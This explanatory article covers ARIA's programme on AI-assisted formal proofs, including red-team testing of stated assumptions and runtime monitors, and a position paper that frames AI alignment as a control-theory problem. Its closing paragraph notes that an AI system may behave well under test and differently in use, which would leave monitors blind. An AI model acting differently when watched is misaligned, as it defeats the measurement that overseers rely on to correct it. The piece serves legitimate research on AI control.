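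ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA opened a further call in September 2026 for teams that will work in eight-week cycles, state their assumptions about attackers, and have a separate team try to break each system. These attacks help check the world model, which was too narrow if the testers break in by violating a stated assumption, such as one about the hardware. If they break in without violating any, the proof or the proved property was wrong.

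It is not yet known whether the proofs will scale, and the ARIA essay *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* says the projects are meant to find out. Physical systems are a later goal, for which Ammann describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, all certified together. This is essentially the Simplex design. The programme ends in 2027, and she hasn't decided whether progress by then will justify another call for applications.

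### Treating the AI system as the plant

Another proposal applies control theory to the AI system itself. In a 2025 position paper, Elija Perrier argued that formal control theory should be central to alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. He describes a stack of layers, from physical hardware up to society, and asks what people can measure and control at each layer and how the layers fit together. The paper proposes a research programme rather than a tested controller.

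Perrier treats the learned system mainly as the thing to be controlled, and its developers, monitoring software and regulators as the controllers. The controlled process differs between layers. At the hardware layer it might be a data centre's power supply, which engineers can model well. At higher layers it is a neural network, and at the top it includes companies and governments.

The network is an unusual plant because its developers have its exact equations, including every weight, and can calculate the output for any input. However, these equations are like a perfect but large simulator rather than a concise model. They also cover only the network. An AI agent's next input depends on what people and other programs do with its last output, so the closed loop includes the outside world, and verifying it still requires a world model.

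In the one-variable plant, x can also stand for how far a general AI system's behaviour departs from what people intended, u for a correction, such as further training, and b for how strongly the system responds to it. With a = 1, the rule u = −0.5x worked for any b between 0 and 4, so feedback can work with only a rough idea of b. This is the best reason to expect control theory to help with systems that nobody can model precisely. But a control theorist would also need b to stay in that range for every kind of behaviour that matters, and training that corrects one behaviour can make another worse, which amounts to a negative b.

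Someone also has to measure x. An altimeter works the same way on a test flight as on any other, but an AI system may behave well during tests and differently in use. The measured x would then be close to zero, and the controller would make no correction.
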